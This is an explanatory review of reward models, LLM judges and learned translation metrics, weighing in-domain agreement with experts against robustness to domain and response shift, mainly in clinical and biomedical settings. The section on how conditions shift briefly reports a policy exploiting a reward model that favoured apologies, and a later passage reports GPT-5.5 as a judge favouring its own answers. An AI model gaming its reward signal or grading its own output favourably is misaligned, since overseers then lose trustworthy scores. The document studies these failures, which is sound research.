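# Specialized reward models and automated judges: agreement with people in one domain against robustness outside it

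## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean to specialize one?

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or ranks the outputs of an AI system in place of a person. Developers rely on them because human judgment is slow and costly, especially when only experts can provide it. For example, a hospital tool might write a short summary of a patient's earlier records for the doctor at the next visit. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians needed about ten minutes to rate one such summary, while a language model using the same rating form took 22 seconds and cost about five cents.

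The saving is worthwhile only if the model's ratings match the physicians'. Developers can often improve that match by specializing the evaluator, which means adapting it to one domain, task or system. A good score within that niche does not show how well the adapted evaluator performs outside it.

### Reward models, LLM judges and learned metrics

Learned evaluators go by three names, largely because separate research communities built them. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that these communities work on the same problem but rarely read each other's work. Fewer than 10% of the papers they cite come from each other's fields.

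A reward model learns from human preferences to score another model's outputs. Developers use the scores to train that model or to choose among its outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built an early one for summaries of Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Paid labelers read a post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. The reward model was a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training pushed that number higher for the summary the labelers preferred.

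An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade or compare outputs. In the most common setup, the judge receives a question and two responses and returns a verdict, sometimes with a written explanation. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this setup. Hospitals also use judges to grade a single text on several criteria, or to flag a defined violation such as a clinical error. The judge in the hospital example graded a summary using the patient's notes and the physicians' own form, which covers nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and brevity.

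Learned metrics come mostly from machine translation. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) developed COMET at the translation company Unbabel. The metric takes a source sentence, a machine translation and a human reference translation, and predicts the quality score a human would give.

Metrics, reward models and LLM judges overlap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models that write a critique of a response before scoring it, much as an LLM judge does. Gehrmann sees breadth as the main difference between metrics and reward models, because a metric usually covers one aspect of quality under a standard definition, whereas a reward model has to cover many tasks and also reflects its owner's rules on matters such as which requests to refuse.

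### From human judgments to a score

Human judgments usually arrive either as preferences between two outputs or as ratings of one output. For preferences, the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality score r and that the probability of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference:

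P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average, over all labeled pairs, of

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the preferred summary leads by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it trails by 2, the pair adds 2.13.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to every score does not change the result, and neither does adding a different constant for each patient's record. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. A summary that scores 3 is not necessarily good, or better than a summary of another patient's record that scores 2.

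For ratings, developers use regression. The evaluator predicts a score f for each item, and training minimizes the average of (f − h)², where h is the human rating. A prediction of 3.5 where the physicians gave 4 has a squared error of 0.25. The main version of COMET learns this way, and the resulting score keeps the units of the human scale.

Ratings are coarser than comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both for the same responses, and annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. But this extra detail added little to accuracy. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, the best regression model reached 93.0% and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from the same starting point reached 92.7%. Combining the two methods gave 94.1%. *A Systematic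 Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) later found regression well ahead across a pool of base models, though the gap was much smaller for the stronger ones. For a lab with a strong base model, the choice of loss is therefore probably minor, while the kind of data its experts can supply, ratings or comparisons, is harder to change later.

### Ways to specialize

A general evaluator is meant for many tasks and is often just a large model with a prompt. Developers turn it into a specialized evaluator in one of these ways:

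- They write the domain's standards into the prompt or a rubric and leave the model's weights alone.
- They fine-tune the weights on labels from the domain's own experts.
- They merge models, averaging the weights of a general reward model with those of a language model that already knows the domain, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) did in *DogeRM* for mathematics and code.

Most studies of automated judges in healthcare do not fine-tune the judge. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 11 used supervised fine-tuning.

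### Measuring, selecting and training

How much harm an evaluator's errors do depends on how its scores are used. Suppose the hospital tool's developers score 1,000 summaries from this month's version and 1,000 from last month's, then compare the averages to see whether the new version is better. A consistent bias, such as a preference for long summaries, would distort the result, but random errors mostly cancel, and the scores do not change the summaries.

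Now suppose the tool drafts 16 summaries per patient and shows the doctor the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-16 sampling. Random errors no longer cancel out, because this procedure favors drafts that the evaluator overrates. If all 16 drafts were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the highest score would overstate that draft's quality by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations of the error.

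Training applies the most pressure. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes a summary, the evaluator scores it, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. After many rounds the policy can produce kinds of text that hardly ever appeared among the original tool's drafts. Stiennon and colleagues restrained it with a penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

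Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to summary y of post x, π_SFT(y | x) is the probability under the model from which training started, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary loses reward if it has become much more probable than it was at the start. This keeps the policy's output close to what the reward model was trained on, which limits overoptimization, where the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

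### Accuracy, kappa and tau

Meta-evaluation measures how well an evaluator's scores match human judgments. The simplest statistic is accuracy, the share of items on which the evaluator and the human give the same label, but a useless evaluator can have high accuracy. If physicians call 80 of 100 summaries good and 20 bad, a judge that labels every summary "good" agrees with them 80% of the time but identifies none of the bad summaries.

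Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label. For the always-"good" judge, p_e is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8, so kappa is 0. A second judge might call 80 of 100 summaries good and 20 bad, and match the physicians on 72 of the first group and 12 of the second, which is 84% agreement. Chance would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.5.

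Real evaluations show the same spread. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) ran 11 language models through a 46-question checklist on 50 hospital discharge summaries and compared the answers with a clinician's. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, matched 64% of the answers with a kappa of 0.046, barely better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 80.4% with a kappa of 0.496. The clinician answered "Yes" about 79% of the time, so a program that always answered "Yes" would have been nearly as accurate as Sonnet 4.5. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a judge and clinicians chose between two texts. Their agreement was 79.6%, with a kappa of 0.591, because the choice was nearly even and chance agreement was only about 50%. The two clinicians reached a kappa of 0.715 with each other, which is a fairer target for the judge than 1.

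Papers do not always compute raw agreement and kappa on the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, and found that every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points above its kappa. The judge with the highest kappa had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. With two evenly split labels, correcting 84.9% for chance would give a kappa of about 0.70. Much of the gap between 0.70 and 0.511 probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the human called a tie.

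One weakness of kappa, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out, is that it depends on how common each label is. A judge that correctly labels 90% of good summaries and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.8 if half the summaries are good, but only 0.43 if 95% are good. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad items, is 90% in both cases, and 50% for a judge that labels everything good.

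When the output is a score or a ranking, translation researchers often use Kendall's tau, which counts pairs:

τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

A pair is concordant if the metric and the human put it in the same order. Four summaries make six pairs, and a metric that gets five right and reverses one has a tau of (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Rei and colleagues used a variant that counts ties in the metric's scores as discordant. On English-to-Czech translation, their best COMET model reached 0.603, against 0.364 for BLEU, an older metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. This means COMET put about 80% of the pairs in the human order and BLEU about 68%.

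A metric can rank systems correctly by their average scores and still misorder individual outputs, so Gehrmann distinguishes system-level from segment-level agreement. Comparing two versions of the hospital tool requires system-level agreement, while picking one of 16 draft summaries requires segment-level agreement, where each segment is a single summary.

### How conditions depart from the training data

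All these statistics describe the data they were computed on. If that data resembles the data used for adaptation, they measure in-domain agreement. Singh and colleagues split an evaluator's input into questions and responses, either of which can change while the other stays the same.

Domain shift is a change in the subject matter or type of request. For example, a judge tuned on cardiology records faces domain shift when the hospital extends the tool to psychiatry. Response shift is a change in the outputs being evaluated, as when the hospital replaces the summarizer with a newer model but the patients stay the same. Both are easy to create in experiments. For domain shift, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) took reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. For response shift, it kept the type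 of prompt and generated new answers with a different model. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) had already tested shifts in prompts and responses, both separately and together.

Optimization also shifts the outputs, moving them toward whatever the evaluator scores highly, even when the high score is a mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy being trained kept producing apologies, its rewards rose, and the training run collapsed.

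More human labels on the starting policy's outputs do not necessarily help once training has changed the policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons of those outputs. It would be the best available fit to human preferences on them, but after a few updates the policy writes different text, for which some other reward model would generally fit better. The argument assumes that no available reward model captures human preferences exactly, which seems safe for anything as varied as the quality of a medical summary.

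### The decision for a hospital summarization tool

Croxford and colleagues set aside 40 of their 200 physician-rated summaries for testing. Their best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted with the rating form and five worked examples. Its intraclass correlation with the physicians (a measure of agreement between numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect) was 0.818. On a different task, grading lists of patients' diagnoses from another hospital database, the correlation was 0.710.

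Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) later reported much less encouraging results in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six open-weight models as judges on documents from a German university hospital. Replacing the experts with these judges changed 57.2% of the grades and reversed 41.7% of the choices between two texts. The language, models and tasks all differed from those in the American study, so the results do not contradict each other, but they do make it risky to assume that one hospital's agreement figure will hold at another.

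A lab that sells such a tool might have a few hundred rated summaries. It could put the form and some examples into a general model's prompt, use most of the ratings to fine-tune a smaller judge that runs on the hospital's own servers, or merge a general reward model with a medical one. It can compare how well these judges agree with the physicians on held-out summaries, but those summaries come from the same wards and the same summarizer as the rest. The hospital may open the tool to new departments, the lab will replace the summarizer within months, and its engineers will want to train the next version on the judge's scores. The lab has to decide how much accuracy on next year's summaries it would give up for better agreement on today's, and it may well want one judge for the monthly quality report and another for training.

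## Do specialized evaluators still beat strong general models in their own domain?

Specialized evaluators still beat general models on several tasks, but mostly by modest margins, and often after training on expert examples that the general models never saw. On other tasks, a general judge with a clear rubric already agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Earlier results favored specialization. COMET became more accurate after training on biomedical labels, and some fine-tuned judges matched GPT-4 on their own tests. General models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison needs current evidence.

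### Summary attribution and translation

Gehrmann ran two small experiments comparing dedicated metrics with large prompted models. The first used SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages. Annotators judged, among other things, whether a summary was attributable to its source article, meaning that the article supports what the summary states. The dataset's creators had fine-tuned mT5-XXL, a multilingual model from Google, on these judgments. Gehrmann gave newer language models the same instructions as the human annotators, tuned the prompt format on validation data, and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Part of the source text was unavailable, so the experiment used 7,793 of the 18,330 test items.

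The fine-tuned model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.59 with the human labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.50 and GPT-5 reached 0.47, while models with less reasoning ranged from 0.42 to 0.48. Gemini's answers matched the human label 73.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best model without a large reasoning budget.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer on 89% of the items, whereas human raters agreed with each other on only 73%. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text. The models seem to share a standard of attribution that differs from the annotators'. If so, averaging the models' verdicts would do little to improve agreement with the annotators.

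The size of that gap is uncertain. Gehrmann does not say whether the 0.59 covers the same 7,793 items as the newer results. The output format may also help the fine-tuned model, because metrics usually produce graded scores, which preserve some information about doubtful cases that is lost in a yes-or-no verdict. Gehrmann says quirks in the annotations could explain part of the difference, and concludes that it is unclear whether LLM judges have caught up with dedicated models on this task.

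The second experiment used RewardBench-M, a multilingual benchmark for reward models. In its translation test, a model must pick which of two translations human evaluators rated higher. The hard subset contains pairs with similar human ratings. Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 2022 model related to COMET with 550 million parameters, with the two best models that the benchmark's creators had tested.

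| Accuracy on hard pairs (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi averages 77% when the translation is in German or Chinese and 59% when it is in English. GPT-4o averages about 71% in German or Chinese and 74% in English. Over all four directions, GPT-4o leads by 72% to 68%, but that result would mislead a company translating its product pages from English into Chinese. The overall averages would also change if the test contained more pairs from one direction than another. Translation is therefore too broad a domain for a single verdict, even though both evaluators cover all four directions.

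Some of these gaps are more reliable than others. The whole-number percentages would fit a test of 100 pairs per direction. At that size, CometKiwi's six-point lead on English to Chinese could easily be due to chance, but its 18-point deficit on Chinese to English probably isn't. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might do better in every column.

### Fine-tuned judges and frontier models in medicine

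There are more recent comparisons in medicine. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) built PrecepTron, a judge that grades written answers to clinical cases. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained a separate adapter for each grading rubric. The training data covered only 2 to 46 cases per task, with scores from physicians who had graded answers for earlier studies.

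The team compared PrecepTron with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, which received only the published rubric. A judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score fell within one point of theirs on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics.

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best general judge |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published teaching cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
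| Diagnoses for emergency patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

PrecepTron matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement on the first three tasks. On the teaching cases, it reached 92%, up from 82% before fine-tuning. On the 19-point rubric, it rose from 46% to 61%, still below Gemini's result. The training set for that rubric was 93 scored answers to two cases.

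No general model was best throughout, and choosing the wrong one could mean a much worse judge. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30%, and Claude 28%. Fine-tuning would protect a lab from a bad choice, but so would comparing the general models on a small set of labeled answers. Ninety-three answers are plenty to reveal a gap that large, and a lab that used them to pick Gemini would have had a better judge than PrecepTron for that rubric without training anything.

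The comparison's larger weakness is that the general models never saw the physicians' examples. Buckley and colleagues tested prompting with examples only on the untuned Qwen3-32B. Five scored examples in the prompt lowered its agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatic prompt optimizer lowered its agreement on management decisions from 72% to 63%. Larger models may make better use of examples. The best judge in the hospital-summary study by Croxford and colleagues was a general model with five examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting for this 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a lab that already has expert labels would also want to know how GPT-5 or Claude performs with those labels in the prompt.

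Fine-tuning on so few labels also needs care because physicians gave high scores to most answers, and a judge can raise its accuracy by learning to do the same. The team countered this by repeating examples with the rarer low and middle scores up to five times in the training data. Without that step, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 while accuracy hardly changed. Even with it, kappa on the emergency cases fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after fine-tuning, although accuracy rose.

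Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had far more labels in *ClinConsensus*. Their benchmark contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 52,209 physician decisions about answers from 12 models, then tested it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 other models. The test therefore includes some response shift, though the team split the data by model, not by case.

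They measured agreement with macro-F1. For each label, "met" or "not met", F1 combines precision P (how often the physicians agree when the judge uses the label) with recall R (how many of the physicians' uses the judge finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model raised its macro-F1 from 0.782 to 0.844 against one group of physicians and from 0.771 to 0.808 against a second. GPT-5.1, with only a prompt, scored 0.779 and 0.738, lower than the 8-billion-parameter model scored before fine-tuning.

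Despite these results, Zheng and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 as the benchmark's main grader, partly because it had not been trained on their physicians' labels and they did not want a judge specialized to the benchmark to produce its headline scores. The choice affected absolute scores more than rankings. Two models appeared in both judges' top three, and four appeared in both judges' top five.

### Strictness and unwritten standards

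GPT-5.1 did poorly partly because it was strict. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A judge can distinguish good answers from bad ones quite well and still disagree with experts about how good an answer must be to meet a criterion.

*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared several general judges with physicians' consensus labels. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the physicians on 81.6% of the criteria, and GPT-5 on 71.8%. The physicians had marked about 85% of the criteria as met, which favors a lenient judge. On the met criteria, gpt-oss-120b was right 84.0% of the time and GPT-5 70.1%. On the unmet criteria, gpt-oss-120b was right 67.9% of the time and GPT-5 81.9%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 76% for both models. The ten-point difference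 in raw agreement therefore comes from the judges' different strictness combined with the mix of labels, and a lab might correct much of it by rewording the prompt.

GPT-5 was also too strict in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), where judges decided whether an answer about a medical image meant the same as the reference answer. GPT-5 rejected 27 answers that two smaller Qwen judges accepted, and an expert agreed with the Qwen judges on 23 of them. Neither Qwen judge had been fine-tuned for the task, and one had only 4 billion parameters.

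But no single correction for strictness works on every task. In the comparison by Buckley and colleagues, Claude awarded an average of 71% of the available points on the teaching cases, where physicians awarded 88%, but 82% on the emergency cases, where physicians awarded 78%. A lab therefore needs some expert labels for each task to find out whether its general judge is too strict or too lenient.

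Fine-tuning a judge on expert labels helps more when the rubric leaves more of the experts' standard unwritten. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) prompted GPT-5.4-mini to judge concrete rubric items, such as whether an answer was factually accurate, and it agreed with trained annotators on 95.37% of 3,864 items. Agreement that high leaves little for fine-tuning to improve, though all the answers came from one model, so the figure may not carry over to others.

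General models did much worse at broad comparisons of quality. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked frontier models to compare AI systems' answers in the same blinded setup that clinical specialists had used. The models generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its average Kendall's tau with the specialists was −0.200. The tau for a panel of several models was also negative, at −0.067. The models did not infer from the instructions everything that shaped the specialists' preferences. Fine-tuning might capture what they missed, but a more explicit rubric would be easier to try first.

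### How much room human disagreement leaves

In healthcare, most researchers use general judges. Of the 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, 43 used judges without medical specialization, including some that were fine-tuned, and six used specialized ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 134 studies, of which 132 used prompt engineering and 10 used fine-tuning. Researchers may choose these methods for convenience as much as for accuracy, since a prompt needs no training labels.

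Agreement with experts is often good. Li and colleagues compiled raw agreement from 13 studies and found a range of 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The median kappa in ten studies was 0.78. But agreement can be fragile. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa for validating medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after the researchers perturbed the concepts.

Agreement depends heavily on the type of task. In the *Scoping Review*, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. But physicians also disagree with each other on complex reasoning. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, macro-F1 ranged from 0.572 to 0.706 between a model and physicians, and from 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. In MedHELM, another medical benchmark, a panel of LLM judges had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with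 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

The review's authors treat disagreement between experts as a ceiling on what a judge can achieve. That is roughly right, but the ceiling is higher than the agreement between two experts. Suppose there is a correct label for each item, "met" or "not met", and each physician gives it with probability a. If their errors are independent, two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

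P(two physicians agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

If a is 0.9, two physicians agree 82% of the time. A judge that always gave the correct label would agree with either of them 90% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because only one of the two labels in each comparison can be wrong. This may help explain how Claude reached 82% agreement on the consultation notes when the physicians reached 77% with each other.

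The same formula changes how to interpret Gehrmann's experiment. If two SEAHORSE raters agree 73% of the time, a is about 0.84, so a perfect judge would agree with a rater about 84% of the time. The best prompted judge, at 73.9%, matched the raters' agreement with each other but was still about ten points below that ceiling. A lab that stops improving its judge once it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may miss useful gains in accuracy.

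The calculation assumes that a correct label exists. But physicians may also disagree because they want different things, such as a brief summary or a thorough one. A judge can then agree with them more than they agree with each other by learning the preferences of the physicians who labeled the data, and further fitting will improve the test score without making the judge more useful to anyone else. Testing on held-out items from the same physicians cannot show whether the judge has learned their preferences or the correct label.

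Labels from a second group of physicians can help show whether a fine-tuned judge has learned a shared standard. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, 80 of the 90 physicians in the first group were residents, while 39 of the 45 in the second were attending physicians, who are more senior. The average macro-F1 between the two groups was 0.772. The fine-tuned judge scored higher than that against each group, as expected if it had learned a shared standard, provided that the training labels did not come from both groups.

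### Whose judgments to fit

The choice of reference can affect measured agreement more than the choice of judge. Li and colleagues describe a study in which one judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first criterion is very lenient, because any answer to a yes-or-no question passes if two experts disagree. The second penalizes a judge when it agrees with a minority that may have had good reasons.

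Experts are the natural group for an evaluator to match when errors are hard to see, as in a summary that omits a drug allergy. Crowd workers cost less, but Gehrmann notes that existing metrics and reward models often outperform raters without expertise. If a general judge is already more accurate than the available annotators, fine-tuning on their labels can teach it their mistakes. Users can better judge whether a summary saves time or a support answer solves the problem, but they may miss factual errors. For a reward model, Gehrmann recommends using preferences from the final system's intended audience, which can be broad and divided.

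Many studies consult very few experts. In the *Scoping Review*, 36 studies involved experts, with a median of three, and 13 involved none. With three annotators, one person's dislike of long summaries can be mistaken for a preference shared across medicine. Labeling more items does not fix this, because the same preference affects every new label that person gives.

Eleven physicians supplied all the scores in PrecepTron's dataset, and Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that their judge inherits the preferences and biases of each study's panel. In one experiment, they gave GPT-5 only the opening words of a teaching case about a 70-year-old woman. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's list of possible diagnoses the maximum score. The researchers call this a borderline decision and tentatively attribute it to the original graders' leniency.

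They also see a use for this dependence. A researcher could replace the generalists' labels with specialists' labels to check whether a study's conclusion still holds, or use a small set of scores from local physicians to adapt a national benchmark. A company whose own policy defines a good answer would adapt an evaluator to match the few people who interpret that policy, but matching three annotators that closely would be a defect in a hospital tool meant to serve many departments.

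### Cost, latency, privacy and a fixed version

Labs also have reasons to specialize besides beating a frontier model. According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuned judges in healthcare trade some agreement with frontier models for reproducibility, lower running costs and the ability to work inside a hospital.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the cost of a proprietary judge as

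total cost = N × (α × B_in + β × B)

where N is the number of outputs, B_in and B are the numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes per output, and α and β are the prices per token. Cost therefore grows in proportion to N, which varies enormously with the use. At the five cents and 22 seconds per summary that Croxford and colleagues reported, a monthly comparison of 2,000 summaries costs $100 and is hardly worth optimizing. A training run that scores a million drafts costs $50,000 and takes about 255 days of judging time, which engineers would have to spread over many parallel requests.

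Privacy can rule out an external judge regardless of price. When Buckley and colleagues tested whether frontier judges favor their own answers, they had to leave out the emergency cases because they could not send the patients' records to outside services. PrecepTron needs only a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, so a hospital can run it on its own hardware.

A local judge also stays the same until its owner changes it. Laddha and colleagues point out that providers of proprietary models can change versions without notice. If that happens between two monthly reports, the hospital cannot tell whether a higher score reflects better summaries or a more lenient judge.

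Yet these arguments all favor a small or locally hosted judge, which need not be specialized. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models as judges without fine-tuning them. Given the reference answer and limited to verdicts of at most ten tokens, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, correctly classified 89.55% of answers across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. When the models instead rated open-ended conversations, Phi-4 fell to ninth place, with a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the scores of much larger models. The best small judge reached 0.57.

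*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* found a similar limit when it compared LLM judges with human experts on sentences generated from sensor data for daily oil-drilling reports. The smaller judges failed to keep track of numerical and terminology requirements even when the prompt broke the evaluation into separate criteria. Larger judges were more consistent, but changing the prompt or the method of combining scores still shifted the results considerably.

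Fine-tuning therefore makes the most sense when a lab has to use a small model for a task without reference answers. The alternative is then the same model without fine-tuning, and PrecepTron beat its own untuned base model on all five medical tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. A lab that can run a large open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b on its own hardware gets privacy and a fixed version without any training, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy or lowers running costs.

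## How do translation metrics fare in a domain they were not trained on?

Translation metrics fine-tuned on human ratings lose much of their advantage on text from a new domain, though the best of them may still beat the alternatives. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested COMET and similar metrics on biomedical text in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. The metrics' clear lead on familiar text over older metrics that only compare strings of words or characters shrank by an average of nearly two-thirds on biomedical text. Translation is a good field for studying this problem because most human ratings come from one public source and researchers know fairly precisely which texts a metric was trained on.

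### How COMET works

COMET consists of an encoder and a regressor. The encoder, usually a multilingual language model called XLM-RoBERTa-large, converts the source sentence, the machine translation and the human reference into three vectors of equal length: s, h and r. In the original design by Rei and colleagues, COMET combines these into one long vector:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

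The symbol ⊙ means that two vectors are multiplied entry by entry. The term |h − r| contains the absolute differences between the entries of h and r, which tend to be small when the translation resembles the reference. The regressor, a small neural network, turns x into a single score. A reference-free version leaves out r, so it can score translations that have no reference, a task called quality estimation.

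The encoder has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. The regressor starts with random weights and learns what a good translation is only from human ratings. Fine-tuning trains COMET by regression on human scores, in two stages. The first uses direct assessments, in which annotators give each translation a number from 0 to 100. The second uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which annotators mark each error and label its type and severity. A formula converts the marks into a score, typically taking off one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Annotators differ so much in strictness that Zouhar and colleagues had to rescale each person's MQM scores before training became stable. Some released versions of COMET stop after the first stage.

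Nearly all of these ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organizers give research teams the same texts to translate, then collect human ratings of the translations.

### Why WMT tests can flatter COMET

WMT also runs the main competition for metrics, which compares each metric's scores with that year's human ratings. The texts are new every year, but domains such as news often carry over, and the rating methods change slowly. The competition therefore tests metrics trained on data from earlier years on data that closely resembles their training data.

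In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) tested metrics on news, social media, e-commerce and chat, and concluded that neural fine-tuned metrics "are not only better, but also robust to different domains." Unbabel, the company behind COMET, credited its 2022 version with "better generalization across domains and language pairs" and presented results on the same WMT22 data. Testing on four domains is fairer than testing on one, but all four consist of everyday language, and the same conference supplied both the training ratings and the test.

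### The biomedical test

Zouhar and colleagues chose a domain further from the training data, biomedical abstracts. They used translations that 21 systems had produced for a separate WMT competition in 2021, covering 11 translation directions. Linguists with experience of medical text made about 25,000 MQM judgments, each on one segment, usually a sentence. The team also commissioned new reference translations because non-native speakers or even machines might have written some of the original references.

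The biomedical text shared somewhat less vocabulary with the four WMT domains than they shared with one another. Its average overlap was 0.436, compared with 0.486 for news. The errors differed more. In the biomedical data, 72% of segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data, but the segments that did have errors scored worse, averaging −7.6 compared with −4.1. A metric for biomedical text therefore has to detect a small number of serious errors.

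Comparing a metric's Kendall's tau in the two domains does not reliably measure its loss of accuracy, because tau also depends on the translations in the test. If most of them are about equally good, even an excellent metric will put many pairs in the wrong order. BLEU, which has no training, had a tau of 0.134 on the WMT data and 0.213 on the biomedical data, so the biomedical pairs were apparently easier for it to order.

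Zouhar and colleagues therefore compared each metric with three that follow fixed rules: BLEU, chrF (which counts shared sequences of characters), and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference).

gain in a domain = τ(metric) − [τ(BLEU) + τ(chrF) + τ(TER)] / 3

The three string metrics had an average tau of 0.142 on the WMT data and 0.168 on the biomedical data. The 2022 version of COMET had a tau of 0.304 on the WMT data and 0.269 on the biomedical data, so its gain over the string metrics' average fell from 0.162 to 0.101. The table gives the same calculation for other metrics.

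| Metric | Fine-tuned on human ratings? | Gain on WMT | Gain on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET 2021, both stages | Yes | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| COMET 2021, first stage only | Yes | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2022, first stage only | Yes | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, with reference | No | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| GEMBA, with reference | No, prompted | 0.138 | −0.009 |

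BERTScore compares the encoder's vectors for the words in the translation and the reference, and Prism uses the probabilities of a translation or paraphrasing model. Neither learns from quality ratings, and their gains held up much better than those of the seven fine-tuned metrics in the study, whose average gain fell from 0.145 to 0.051.

The ranking of the metrics also changed. The two-stage version of COMET was the best metric on WMT data, but on biomedical text it fell behind both versions that skipped the second stage. Someone who chose a metric from the WMT results would have picked the wrong version for medical abstracts.

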